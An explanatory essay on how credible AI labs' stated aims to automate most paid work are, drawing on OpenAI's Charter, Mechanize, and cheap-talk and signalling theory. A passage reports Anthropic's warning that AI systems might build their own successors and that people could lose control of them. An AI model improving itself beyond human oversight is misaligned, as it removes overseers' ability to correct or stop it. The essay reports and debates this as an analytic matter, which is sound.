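# AI labs' stated aim of automating most economically valuable work: how credible it is and how outsiders should weigh it

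## What the labs say they are trying to build

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose term for AI with the breadth of human ability, rather than skill at one task such as chess or reading X-rays. A handful of companies, known in the field as labs, say they are trying to build it or something beyond it. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are well-funded rivals. Each has a mission statement, and the most quoted is OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

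Much of the talk about labs planning to automate most jobs goes back to that phrase. Some people read it literally and others as marketing. It commits OpenAI to something less definite than it looks, which matters when choosing between those readings.

### The 2018 definition, word by word

"Highly autonomous" concerns how much is left for a person to do. Automation means that AI does a task in place of a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person do it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) illustrates the difference with cleaning a room. A cleaner given a vacuum, or a robotic arm for picking up trash, still has to be in every room, but a thousand robots that do the whole job can clean a thousand rooms with no workers. OpenAI's wording suggests full automation, but "highly" sets no threshold. A coding system that works alone for a day and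 then hands its results to an engineer for review is somewhere between augmentation and full automation, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether it qualifies as highly autonomous.

OpenAI does not say whether AGI must "outperform" the average worker in a trade or the best one. It also doesn't mention cost. Software that drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs more per contract outperforms the lawyer in one sense, yet would replace nobody. More importantly, "outperform" describes ability, not what employers do about it. A hospital might keep all its radiologists after software had overtaken them, because the law requires a doctor's signature or because patients want to talk to a person. The software would still meet the definition. Conversely, a firm might replace its staff with a machine that does the job worse but far more cheaply. AGI in OpenAI's sense could therefore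 exist while nearly everyone still has a job, and large job losses could happen without it.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but whether a machine meets that threshold depends on whether one counts jobs, wages or tasks. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, forty work at computers and earn $100,000 a year each, and sixty work with their hands and earn $40,000 each. A machine that outperforms all forty computer workers has overtaken people in only 40% of jobs, but those jobs account for $4 million of the $6.4 million in total wages, or 62.5%. It therefore meets the threshold by wages but not by number of jobs. A machine could also meet it by number of tasks, doing nine-tenths of the tasks in every job, and still leave some work in each job that only a person can do.

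The definition also leaves open which year's work counts. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, writes that 90% of people were farmers as recently as 200 years ago. Machinery now does much of the ploughing and reaping that those people did by hand, though it would not meet the definition's autonomy requirement, since most tractors have drivers. People moved into other jobs, and those jobs became the economically valuable work. If the definition refers to whatever work people are paid for at the time, the threshold moves each time machines take over some of that work. If it refers to the work of 2018, the threshold is fixed, but as jobs change, crossing it would be less and less relevant to workers' own prospects.

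The obvious measure of "economically valuable work" is pay, which excludes looking after one's own children but includes a nanny doing the same thing. OpenAI's wording doesn't limit the definition to computer work, so it also covers nurses, cooks and electricians. People discussing AGI often shift from "most work" to "most work that someone can do at a screen", which is a much smaller target. In the imaginary economy above, a lab could announce AGI based on the wage bill while a critic denied it by pointing to the sixty manual workers, and both positions would fit the definition.

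### Building AGI is the means

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in the same sentence that states the company's mission, which is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI writes that it "will attempt to directly build" AGI but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". If a project that shares its values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Under the Charter, building AGI is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for OpenAI to fulfil its mission.

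Saying that OpenAI's mission is to automate most work is therefore a misquotation, but it is close to accurate as a description of the plan, because OpenAI is trying to build AGI and defines AGI as machines that are better than people at most paid work. The Charter contains no statement that those machines should take people's jobs, and no account of how people would live if they did. The closest it comes is a commitment to use any influence OpenAI gains over AGI "for the benefit of all", and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power".

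### What the other companies' pages contain

OpenAI still has the Charter on its website, but its *About* page now describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. Most of the other labs' pages also describe their goal without mentioning work.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its main self-description, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is mostly about safety and reliability. Anthropic expects AI to have a "vast impact on the world", but the document does not use the term AGI or mention AI doing paid jobs.

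Google DeepMind says AI will "ultimately" become AGI, and it lists "transform work" among its hopes for the technology, alongside advancing science and serving diverse communities. Its one-line mission, which also appears on the page for its video *Finding humour in AI*, is even more general. When Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab from Demis Hassabis in August 2026, he repeated the mission, said it "does not change", and also described the lab as progressing toward AGI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

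xAI has changed its owner and its name but hardly its theme. xAI's *Our Mission*, an older page, is about understanding the universe and speeding up human scientific discovery. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, and Fortune (2026) quoted Musk's grander version for the occasion, "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". The current page, SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, is more modest and reads as a promise of augmentation: tools for researchers.

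| Company | Purpose or goal in its own words | Does work come into it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 Charter | ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Yes, in the definition of AGI |
| OpenAI, current page | the same | No |
| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | No |
| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | In passing, elsewhere on its site |
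| Meta | "to bring personal superintelligence to everyone" | Yes, as an aim Meta ascribes to others |
| SpaceXAI | "to build AI tools that assist researchers" | Only as help for researchers |

None of the five labs' current mission statements gives automating work as the lab's own purpose. This is weak evidence about what they intend, because a company can sell software that does an accountant's job without mentioning accountancy in its mission statement, and systems "generally smarter than humans" would presumably also be better than humans at most jobs. But anyone who attributes the aim to "the labs" based on their mission statements is relying heavily on one definition from 2018.

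Meta's letter differs from the other labs' statements because Zuckerberg brings up automation in order to reject it as a goal. He says others in the industry want superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", with humanity living "on a dole of its output", whereas Meta's version would help individuals pursue their own goals. The head of a rival company treats the aim as real, but he names nobody, and he was recruiting customers and engineers for an alternative, so he had a strong incentive to describe competitors unfavorably.

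### Mechanize, which names the goal outright

The plainest statement of the aim comes from Mechanize, a small supplier to the labs, whose website gives its long-term goal as "to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy". This goes well beyond OpenAI's Charter, which covers only "most" work and refers to the ability to outperform humans rather than to automation itself. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote the essay with the room-cleaning example, founded Mechanize in San Francisco in 2025 after working at the AI research group Epoch AI.

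Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI labs can train their models, but does not train models itself. The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted towards whatever scored well. A lab gives its model a job in one of these environments, such as adding a feature to an application or finding a bug, and the environment grades the result to produce the score. The Decoder described the simulations as imitating an office worker's screen, with email inboxes, Slack and code editors. Mechanize aims to automate the whole economy but is starting with computer work, and software engineering is its first target. Its market estimate nevertheless included all human wages, which Fortune reported at the launch that the company had put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide.

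The labs buy the environments, so they want models that can do software jobs from start to finish. In August 2026 Google was also in talks to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). By September Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, reportedly with more than a dozen engineers, while Mechanize continued under Guive Assadi, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Business Insider. The same report attributes the deal to some recent Google models being poor at programming. That is enough to explain the deal, and Google could have made it without sharing Mechanize's long-term goal.

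### Four claims in one sentence

A statement such as "we are building AGI for the benefit of humanity" contains four claims: the company is really trying to build AGI (aim), AGI can be built (feasibility), it will be built by some date (timing), and everyone will gain and the company will keep its related promises (benefit).

Besiroglu stated the aim in its plainest form at an event in San Francisco in 2025: "Our goal is to fully automate work." Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), drawing on the New York Times, reports that he added that he wanted it "as fast as possible". Outsiders can look for evidence of whether he meant it in what his company does.

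Barnett and his co-founders argue in their essay that a machine can in principle do any task, and that one that needs no human is worth far more than one that does, so somebody will build it whatever anyone else decides. They support this with cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminium on different continents in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The essay also addresses apparent counterexamples. They say that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and that nobody has cloned humans because the advantage would take decades to arrive.

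The argument explains why a company that could build a fully autonomous worker would do so, but it assumes that a company could build one. The list of simultaneous inventions also leaves out things that people tried and failed to invent.

The same three founders disagree about when full automation will arrive. Barnett estimated 10 to 20 years, while Erdil and Besiroglu expected 20 to 30, according to Outsource Accelerator. Zuckerberg wrote in 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably decide its path. OpenAI gave no date in its Charter and called the timeline uncertain.

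Claims about the benefits of automation are easy to confuse. OpenAI's mission refers to benefiting all of humanity. Barnett and colleagues claim that the upside of automating every job, including cures and longer lives as well as material wealth, will probably far exceed the downsides. The total benefit can rise while many people lose, so their claim could be true even if automation doesn't benefit all of humanity. Zuckerberg's remark about a dole raises a further objection, that people might receive enough to live on and still be worse off because they had no part in producing it.

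A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. A lab could sincerely want to automate most work and be unable to do it, just as alchemists sincerely wanted to make gold. Someone might believe that AI will soon outperform people at most paid work but that the owners of the machines will keep the proceeds, and so reject only the claim about benefit. Another person might regard one lab's talk of AGI as a pitch to investors and still expect most work to be automated eventually, because competition will push some other company to do it.

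Some of the claims depend on each other. A forecast date assumes the technology is possible, and the promised benefits usually depend on somebody building it first. But people often use evidence for one claim as if it supported another. If a lab spends billions of dollars on computers, that suggests it is trying to build the technology, but not that a laid-off bookkeeper will share in the gains. If its forecast slips by five years, the forecast was wrong, but the lab may have been trying all along.

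## When an announcement tells outsiders anything: the theory

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can enforce it. A sentence about AGI on a company's website comes close to this, since a lab with no such plan could post the same sentence just as easily. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that listeners still should not ignore such messages, because people act on them and a speaker who misleads people may be harmed by what they do.

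Their example is Sally, who wants to work for a firm called Rayco. Rayco has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can take her word. But if the demanding job pays more and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able, and Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

AI labs probably benefit from exaggerating, but only up to a point. A lab gains if investors think its systems are better than they are, because they will pay more for its shares. But a customer who buys its AI bookkeeping software will want a refund if the software doesn't work.

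### How much a biased speaker can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this middle case, and a 2025 lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version. Applied to AI, it goes like this:

- A lab knows how far its systems can go, as a number t between 0 (no paid work) and 1 (all of it). Outsiders know only that every value is equally likely.
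- The lab makes a statement, and outsiders then settle on an estimate, y.
- Outsiders want y to equal t, and they lose (y − t)² if it doesn't. The lab wants y to equal t + b, and loses (y − t − b)². Outsiders know b, which is the lab's bias.

Suppose b is 0.1. Exact figures are then useless. If outsiders believed every number they heard, a lab at 0.5 would report 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from every claim wouldn't help, because the lab would then report 0.7. Farrell and Rabin point out that the speaker can undo any fixed discount in the same way.

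Outsiders can believe the lab if its vocabulary is vaguer. Suppose it can say only "low", for anything from 0 to 0.3, or "high", for anything from 0.3 to 1. Outsiders who hear "low" estimate 0.15, the middle of that range, and those who hear "high" estimate 0.65. A lab at exactly 0.3 would like them to think 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. A lab at 0.2 would like them to think 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but saying "high" would raise the estimate too far.

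The cut-off is 1/2 − 2b. More generally, each range has to be 4b longer than the one below it, or labs near the boundary would claim the higher word. With b at 0.1, three messages would need ranges of length d, d + 0.4 and d + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, so two is the maximum. A smaller bias of 0.05 allows three messages: "low" (up to about 0.13), "medium" (up to about 0.47) and "high". When b reaches 0.25, the "low" range shrinks to nothing, and at that bias or above, nothing the lab says can move outsiders from their initial estimate of 0.5.

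So a vague claim isn't necessarily dishonest. With a bias of 0.1, a lab whose systems are at 0.95 can't credibly say so, and outsiders who hear "high" should expect only 0.65. Admissions are also more informative than boasts, because "low" narrows the possibilities to a range of 0.3, compared with 0.7 for "high".

The example assumes that outsiders know b, but nobody outside a lab knows exactly how much it wants to exaggerate, and that amount presumably changes when the lab is raising money. There is also always an outcome, which economists call babbling, in which outsiders ignore everything the lab says, so the lab has no reason to choose its words carefully, and outsiders are right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when people share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie, and they add that real people seem to lie less than the theory predicts.

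### Announcing a plan

"We are building AGI" is a statement of intent, and Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants listeners to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once listeners believe it.

Farrell and Rabin illustrate the difference with two hunters, Artemis and Calliope. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, she gets nothing and the other gets 8 from having the rabbits to herself. Artemis announces that she will hunt stag. This is self-committing, because if Calliope believes her and hunts stag, Artemis does best by hunting stag too. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag so that she gets 8 rather than 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded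 that Calliope should not believe the announcement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of this argument but suspect that the announcement would still do a good deal to bring about the stag hunt.

A lab's stated aim fails the self-signalling test, since a lab that only wanted a higher valuation would also like investors to believe it. But the aim may be partly self-committing. If investors and engineers believe the announcement, the lab ends up with a lot of capital and a staff who joined to build AGI. Trying to build it may then be the lab's most attractive option, so an aim first announced to attract investors could become sincere.

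### One statement, two audiences

Labs usually speak to more than one audience at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a speaker whose public message reaches two groups that react differently. In one example, a firm wants bond-raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it isn't. Although neither audience should believe what the firm tells it in private, both may have reason to believe what the firm says in front of the other.

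Suppose an AI lab is either a "replacer", which intends to replace workers, or a "toolmaker", which intends only to sell them software. Outsiders can't tell which. Investors like to hear "we replace labour", because software that does a whole job can sell for something closer to a salary. Voters dislike the claim and will push for taxes or restrictions if they believe it. The table shows five cases with invented payoffs, measured against saying "we only help workers".

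| Value to the lab if investors believe "we replace labour" (replacer / toolmaker) | Cost if voters believe it | Net gain from saying it in public (replacer / toolmaker) | What the public statement conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / −2 | 6 | 4 / −8 | The truth |
| 10 / −2 | 12 | −2 / −14 | Nothing, since both deny it |
| 10 / 4 | 3 | 7 / 1 | Nothing, since both say it |
| 10 / 4 | 6 | 4 / −2 | The truth |
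| 10 / 4 | 12 | −2 / −8 | Nothing, since both deny it |

In the top two rows, investors punish disappointment, so a toolmaker loses by passing itself off as a replacer. A lab speaking only to these investors would tell the truth. If voters are also listening and their anger lowers the lab's payoff by 6, a replacer still gains by admitting its plans, and voters learn something that no lab would have told them privately. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline. If voters' anger lowers the payoff by 12, the replacer denies its plans, and investors lose information they could have had in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion.

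In the other three rows, investors reward the claim "we replace labour" without checking it. Both kinds of lab want the money, but it is worth more to a replacer, which has an expensive project to spend it on. In private, both would make this claim to investors and tell voters the opposite. But a public statement is credible if the voters' anger lowers a lab's payoff by between 4 and 10, enough to deter the toolmaker but not the replacer. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It works only if investors' belief is worth more to the lab that means what it says. If it were worth 10 to both, no level of public anger would deter only the toolmaker.

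In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind in a laboratory. Speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts only uninformative messages. Adding a second audience changed the communication between the speaker and the first audience.

A lab can also decline to be specific. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay at the firm as long as she thinks she has a chance. The boss could credibly announce who will get the job, but the other candidate would then leave, so the boss prefers not to say. A lab is in a similar position if investors already assume that it will replace workers and voters assume that it won't. In the fourth row, a replacer nets 4 by speaking plainly, but would get the full 10 by saying nothing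 definite. A stated mission to benefit humanity would be vague enough for this purpose, although a toolmaker or an idealist might write the same thing.

By this reasoning, Tamay Besiroglu's public remark that Mechanize wants to "fully automate work" deserves more belief than the same words in a private pitch, but only a little more. Mechanize is a small supplier with no consumer product, so it has less to fear from angry voters than Google does.

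### What makes a cost informative

Speakers who can't make their words credible can do something expensive instead. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) showed that the action must also cost less for people who have the quality they want to signal. In its example, one group of job applicants has a productivity of 1 and another has a productivity of 2. Employers can't see which group an applicant belongs to, but they can see the applicant's education. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, and it doesn't make anyone better at the job.

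Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting that much education costs a less productive applicant 1.5, which would leave 0.5, so they do better to skip it and take 1. It costs a more productive applicant 0.75, which leaves 1.25, so they study. Employers' belief that educated applicants are more productive is therefore correct, as it would be with any requirement between 1 and 2 units. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it, however expensive it was.

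An action is therefore a useful signal if it would hurt a sender who doesn't mean it more than one who does. A large data centre is a doubtful signal of intent to automate most work, because a lab that only wanted to run a popular chatbot could also use one, or rent it out. A contract under which customers pay only for jobs that the software finishes without human help would be a better signal, because a lab with no serious plan to build such software would lose money on every contract.

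CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in 2023 and distinguished four kinds of cost. The examples here are hypothetical ones for a lab:

- Tying hands: the sender pays later if it breaks its word, as when a chief executive publicly promises a product by a certain date.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, whatever happens afterwards, as with a finished building.
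- Installment costs: the sender will pay in future, whatever happens, as with the yearly upkeep of that building.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn some of it back, as with a deposit that a lab recovers by keeping a promise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains how such signals can fail. The paper is about states promising not to use powerful AI to crush their rivals, but much of the argument also applies to companies. A state that plans to break the promise gains even more from its rivals' trust than an honest state does, so it will accept any sunk cost that an honest state would. Similarly, a lab that cares only about its share price will pay for a data centre if doing so raises its market value by more than the data centre costs.

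They also point out that intentions change. A company can send an honest signal and then replace its chief executive or, like xAI, acquire a new owner. A penalty that looks huge today may also look trivial to whoever controls very powerful AI, which is a particular problem for promises to share the gains. A $10 billion penalty might restrain a lab now, but would hardly matter to one that had automated half the economy.

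Labs can also earn belief without burning money. Spence noted that job applicants are in the market too rarely to build a reputation, so signalling costs take its place. Labs make announcements often enough to build a reputation or ruin it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) lists reliable past behaviour and repeated dealings among the things that can make free messages credible. Labs can also publish evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* separates cheap talk from models of this kind, in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. If anyone can reproduce a lab's published test results, outsiders need not worry about whether they are true, only about which results the lab left out.

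### An illustrative update

Bayes' rule shows how far a signal should move someone's opinion. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 200 labs sincerely intend to automate most work. Ninety of the sincere labs announce that aim, and so do 60 of the others. Of the 150 labs that announce it, 90 are sincere, so an announcement should raise an outsider's belief that a lab is sincere from 50% to 60%.

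Next, suppose that 80% of sincere labs make some costly commitment and only 10% of insincere labs do. Of the labs that made the announcement, 72 sincere ones and 6 insincere ones would also make the commitment. An outsider who sees both should be about 92% confident that a lab is sincere (72 out of 78). The announcement multiplies the odds of sincerity by 1.5 (90/60) and the commitment multiplies them by 8 (80/10), so even odds become 12 to 1. A sceptic who began at 10% would end up at about 57%.

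The estimate changes mostly because only 10% of insincere labs would make the commitment. If the commitment were a data centre that 40% of insincere labs would also build, the final probability that the lab is sincere would be 75%.

Multiplying the odds like this assumes that the two signals are independent among sincere labs and among insincere ones. For example, insincere labs that make the announcement must be no more likely to make the commitment than insincere labs that keep quiet. A funding round could easily break this assumption, because an insincere lab could make the announcement to attract money and then spend the money on the commitment. If all ten insincere labs that make the commitment had also made the announcement, the final figure would be 88%.

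Repetition is a worse problem. If any lab willing to state its aim in one interview would state it in four, an outsider who starts at 50% should move to 60% after the first interview and stay there after the other three. An outsider who counts each interview as fresh evidence will end up at 84%.

The employers in Spence's model could correct their mistakes because they eventually found out how productive each new worker was. Outsiders can observe only a few AI labs and may never learn which were sincere. Nobody can measure figures like the 60% and the 10%, so reasonable people can draw quite different conclusions from the same commitment.

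### Sincere and wrong

A lab can sincerely aim to automate most work and still fail. Suppose a lab that really tries has a 30% chance of succeeding within 20 years, and one that doesn't try has no chance. If an outsider's confidence that the lab is sincere rises from 60% to 92%, their estimate of its chance of success rises from 18% to about 28%. Even certainty that the lab is sincere would raise the estimate only to 30%. Raising it further would require evidence about the technology.

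Sincerity has some bearing on feasibility, because labs know things that outsiders don't, such as how their unreleased models perform. If people with that knowledge stake their own money on full automation, their confidence is some evidence that it is feasible. But the example with "low" and "high" assumed that the lab knew t. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, drops that assumption and studies senders who must first acquire their information, usually at a cost. A lab can pay to test the systems it already has, but it can't get a reliable answer about systems that nobody has invented yet.

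Mechanize's three founders all say they want full automation, but their estimates of when it will arrive differ. All three may be sincere, but at least one is almost certainly wrong about the timing.

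## Why many observers discount the claims, and the replies

People who doubt the labs disagree about what is wrong with the claims. Some think the labs don't mean what they say. Others think the goal is meaningless or out of reach, or that it will take far longer than the labs expect. These doubts apply to different claims among the four: aim, feasibility, timing and benefit.

### Alarm as advertising

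Many critics think AI labs' warnings of mass unemployment or human extinction serve the labs' own interest, even though companies usually play down the dangers of what they sell. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth this much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing the word "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

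In *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'*, an excerpt from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) call claims about machine consciousness "a tactic to sell you on AI". They add that the hype also harms ordinary people outside the investment world by telling them they are going to be out of a job. In their view, people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of an AI apocalypse are both selling the belief that powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

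Anthropic gave these critics a test case on June 4, 2026, when it published *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. They warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that people could lose control of the result. They thought an effective slowdown would probably be good.

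The timing invited suspicion. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had filed confidential papers for a share sale the week before and that investors had recently valued it at $965 billion. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would hold back its rivals. Anthropic denies this. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the post was mostly strategic marketing, though he thought the reported productivity gains were probably real. Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that the company wanted to "give people a sense of what's coming".

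Favaro and Clark wanted only for the world to have the option of a global pause, although Fortune reported in its headline that Anthropic was urging one. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and each could check that the others had stopped. Nobody can check this yet, so the offer did not require Anthropic to do anything when it made it. In February the company had dropped a commitment that might have constrained it, a promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone".

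The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a tougher test (quoted in Willison 2026). He said the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI research but let everyone else have it, so that the frontier stops moving. He said Anthropic was doing the reverse. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, but he objects to the inconsistency. His objection is better than the one about the date of the share sale, because it concerns what Anthropic does with its own model.

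So the June offer is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to slow down, but doubting the offer is no reason to doubt that the company aims to build AGI. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think the offer was genuine because he believed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to go "full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). If he is right, Anthropic is trying to build very capable AI as fast as it can.

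The argument came back in September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. He thinks slower progress at the frontier would protect the companies already there from competition. Agreement among these rivals doesn't settle the matter, because all of them are near the front and would benefit from a slowdown that mainly held back newcomers.

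### Who warns, and what it costs them

The largest technology companies mostly play down fears of AI, whereas they would presumably encourage them if frightening people were good for business. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. The warnings have come mainly from Musk and the heads of specialised labs, and some predate the labs' products. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

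This is decent evidence against the idea that the whole industry made up the fear, but weaker evidence against the charge that a particular lab exploits it. Microsoft and Amazon have profitable businesses to protect. A young lab has to persuade investors to fund something that doesn't exist yet, so it may gain from alarm even if Microsoft wouldn't. Altman also became more cheerful as OpenAI grew, and by late 2023 he was saying he didn't think humans would go extinct. He may have changed his mind, or he may have warned people for as long as it helped. All these remarks are also about extinction, not jobs.

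The labs' most vocal critic on jobs is Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most of them use. In an interview, he called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of AI eliminating half of entry-level jobs (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). That is Amodei's forecast, though Huang named nobody. He blames vanity more than salesmanship for such talk. In July he told Axios that the darkest predictions were "complete nonsense" (The Next Web, *Jensen Huang calls the AI jobs panic ‘complete nonsense’*). Huang has a great deal to gain from AI spending, so his objections suggest that predicting mass unemployment is not the best way to sell AI.

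Warning about job losses has also become bad for the labs' business. CTV News' *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings* reports that Altman told a conference in Sydney he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by now, and that his "intuitions were just off". Amodei softened his tone as well. Their companies were preparing to sell shares, and many Americans had turned hostile to AI. *AI's permanent underclass problem*, by precariatmusings, quotes the economics blogger Noah Smith, who summed up the industry's message as a promise to put customers and their descendants on welfare forever, and called it a bad sales pitch.

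Critics have therefore read both alarm and reassurance before a share sale as marketing. Either reading may be right about a particular statement, but if both count as proof, no statement could contradict the critics' theory. Farrell and Gibbons's work on two audiences suggests that it is more useful to look for claims a lab keeps making to people who dislike hearing them.

A lab can have a sales motive and still be sincere. Serazio says that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, and Seymour doesn't doubt that the Anthropic researchers who warned of extinction in September believed what they said. The marketing argument is a reason to give a lab's announcements little weight as evidence of its aim. It isn't evidence about whether the aim is feasible, since companies advertise both effective and ineffective drugs.

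### A goal too vague to be true or false

Bender and Hanna point out that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition. Their main example is a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4. An early version took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributed differences in intelligence between racial groups mostly to genes. Bender and Hanna told the researchers about the editorial's origins, who then removed both the citation and the definition. Bender and Hanna conclude that nobody can measure general intelligence in people or machines, so nobody can show that a machine has it.

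Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the complaint back to the 1950s. John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label for a summer project that covered programming languages, neural networks and several other topics, and "artificial intelligence" appealed to their funder. People now apply the term to software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess or transcribes speech. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects similar objections from other researchers, who dispute the scientific standing of claims about AGI and question the motives behind them.

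OpenAI's Charter avoids part of this problem because it defines AGI by paid work and doesn't mention intelligence. An employer doesn't need a theory of the mind to judge whether software does a bookkeeper's job better than the bookkeeper. The definition is vague about what "most" means and which year's work counts, but it clearly includes a machine that could do every paid job and excludes one that could do none. Mechanize's goal of automating all valuable work is less vague.

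The vagueness of "AGI" seriously weakens claims about timing, because a lab that says AGI will arrive by 2030 and also decides what counts as AGI can hardly be wrong. It weakens claims about benefit just as much, since nobody has said how much each person must gain before AGI "benefits all of humanity". But critics who argue that the term is meaningless can't also claim that AGI is impossible, because "AGI will never be built" would then be meaningless too.

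### Versions of "it can't be done"

Seymour describes a language model as a fixed function that has no more goals than a thermostat does. That may be correct, but it matters more to arguments about rogue AI than to arguments about automating work. A machine can do a job without having goals, as a thermostat does when it adjusts heating that someone once had to adjust by hand.

Other doubts were reasonable in 2023 but have since proved wrong. One was that language models produce plausible text but can't finish a piece of work. By early 2026, according to Anthropic's post, Claude could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours, up from four minutes two years before. Another was that a person has to direct every step. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents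 devised and ran their own experiments, and closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Doubts about models' judgement have held up better. Anthropic also took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Its best model made a better choice than the researcher 64% of the time. When the researcher had made a strong choice, the models beat it only about 20% of the time.

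Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out research and write papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Anthropic, however, reports a 76% success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic had another copy of Claude grade the work, and its example of an open-ended task was finding out why thousands of training jobs kept crashing. An engineer can check that work by seeing whether the crashes have stopped, but has no similar way to check whether a paper is worth reading.

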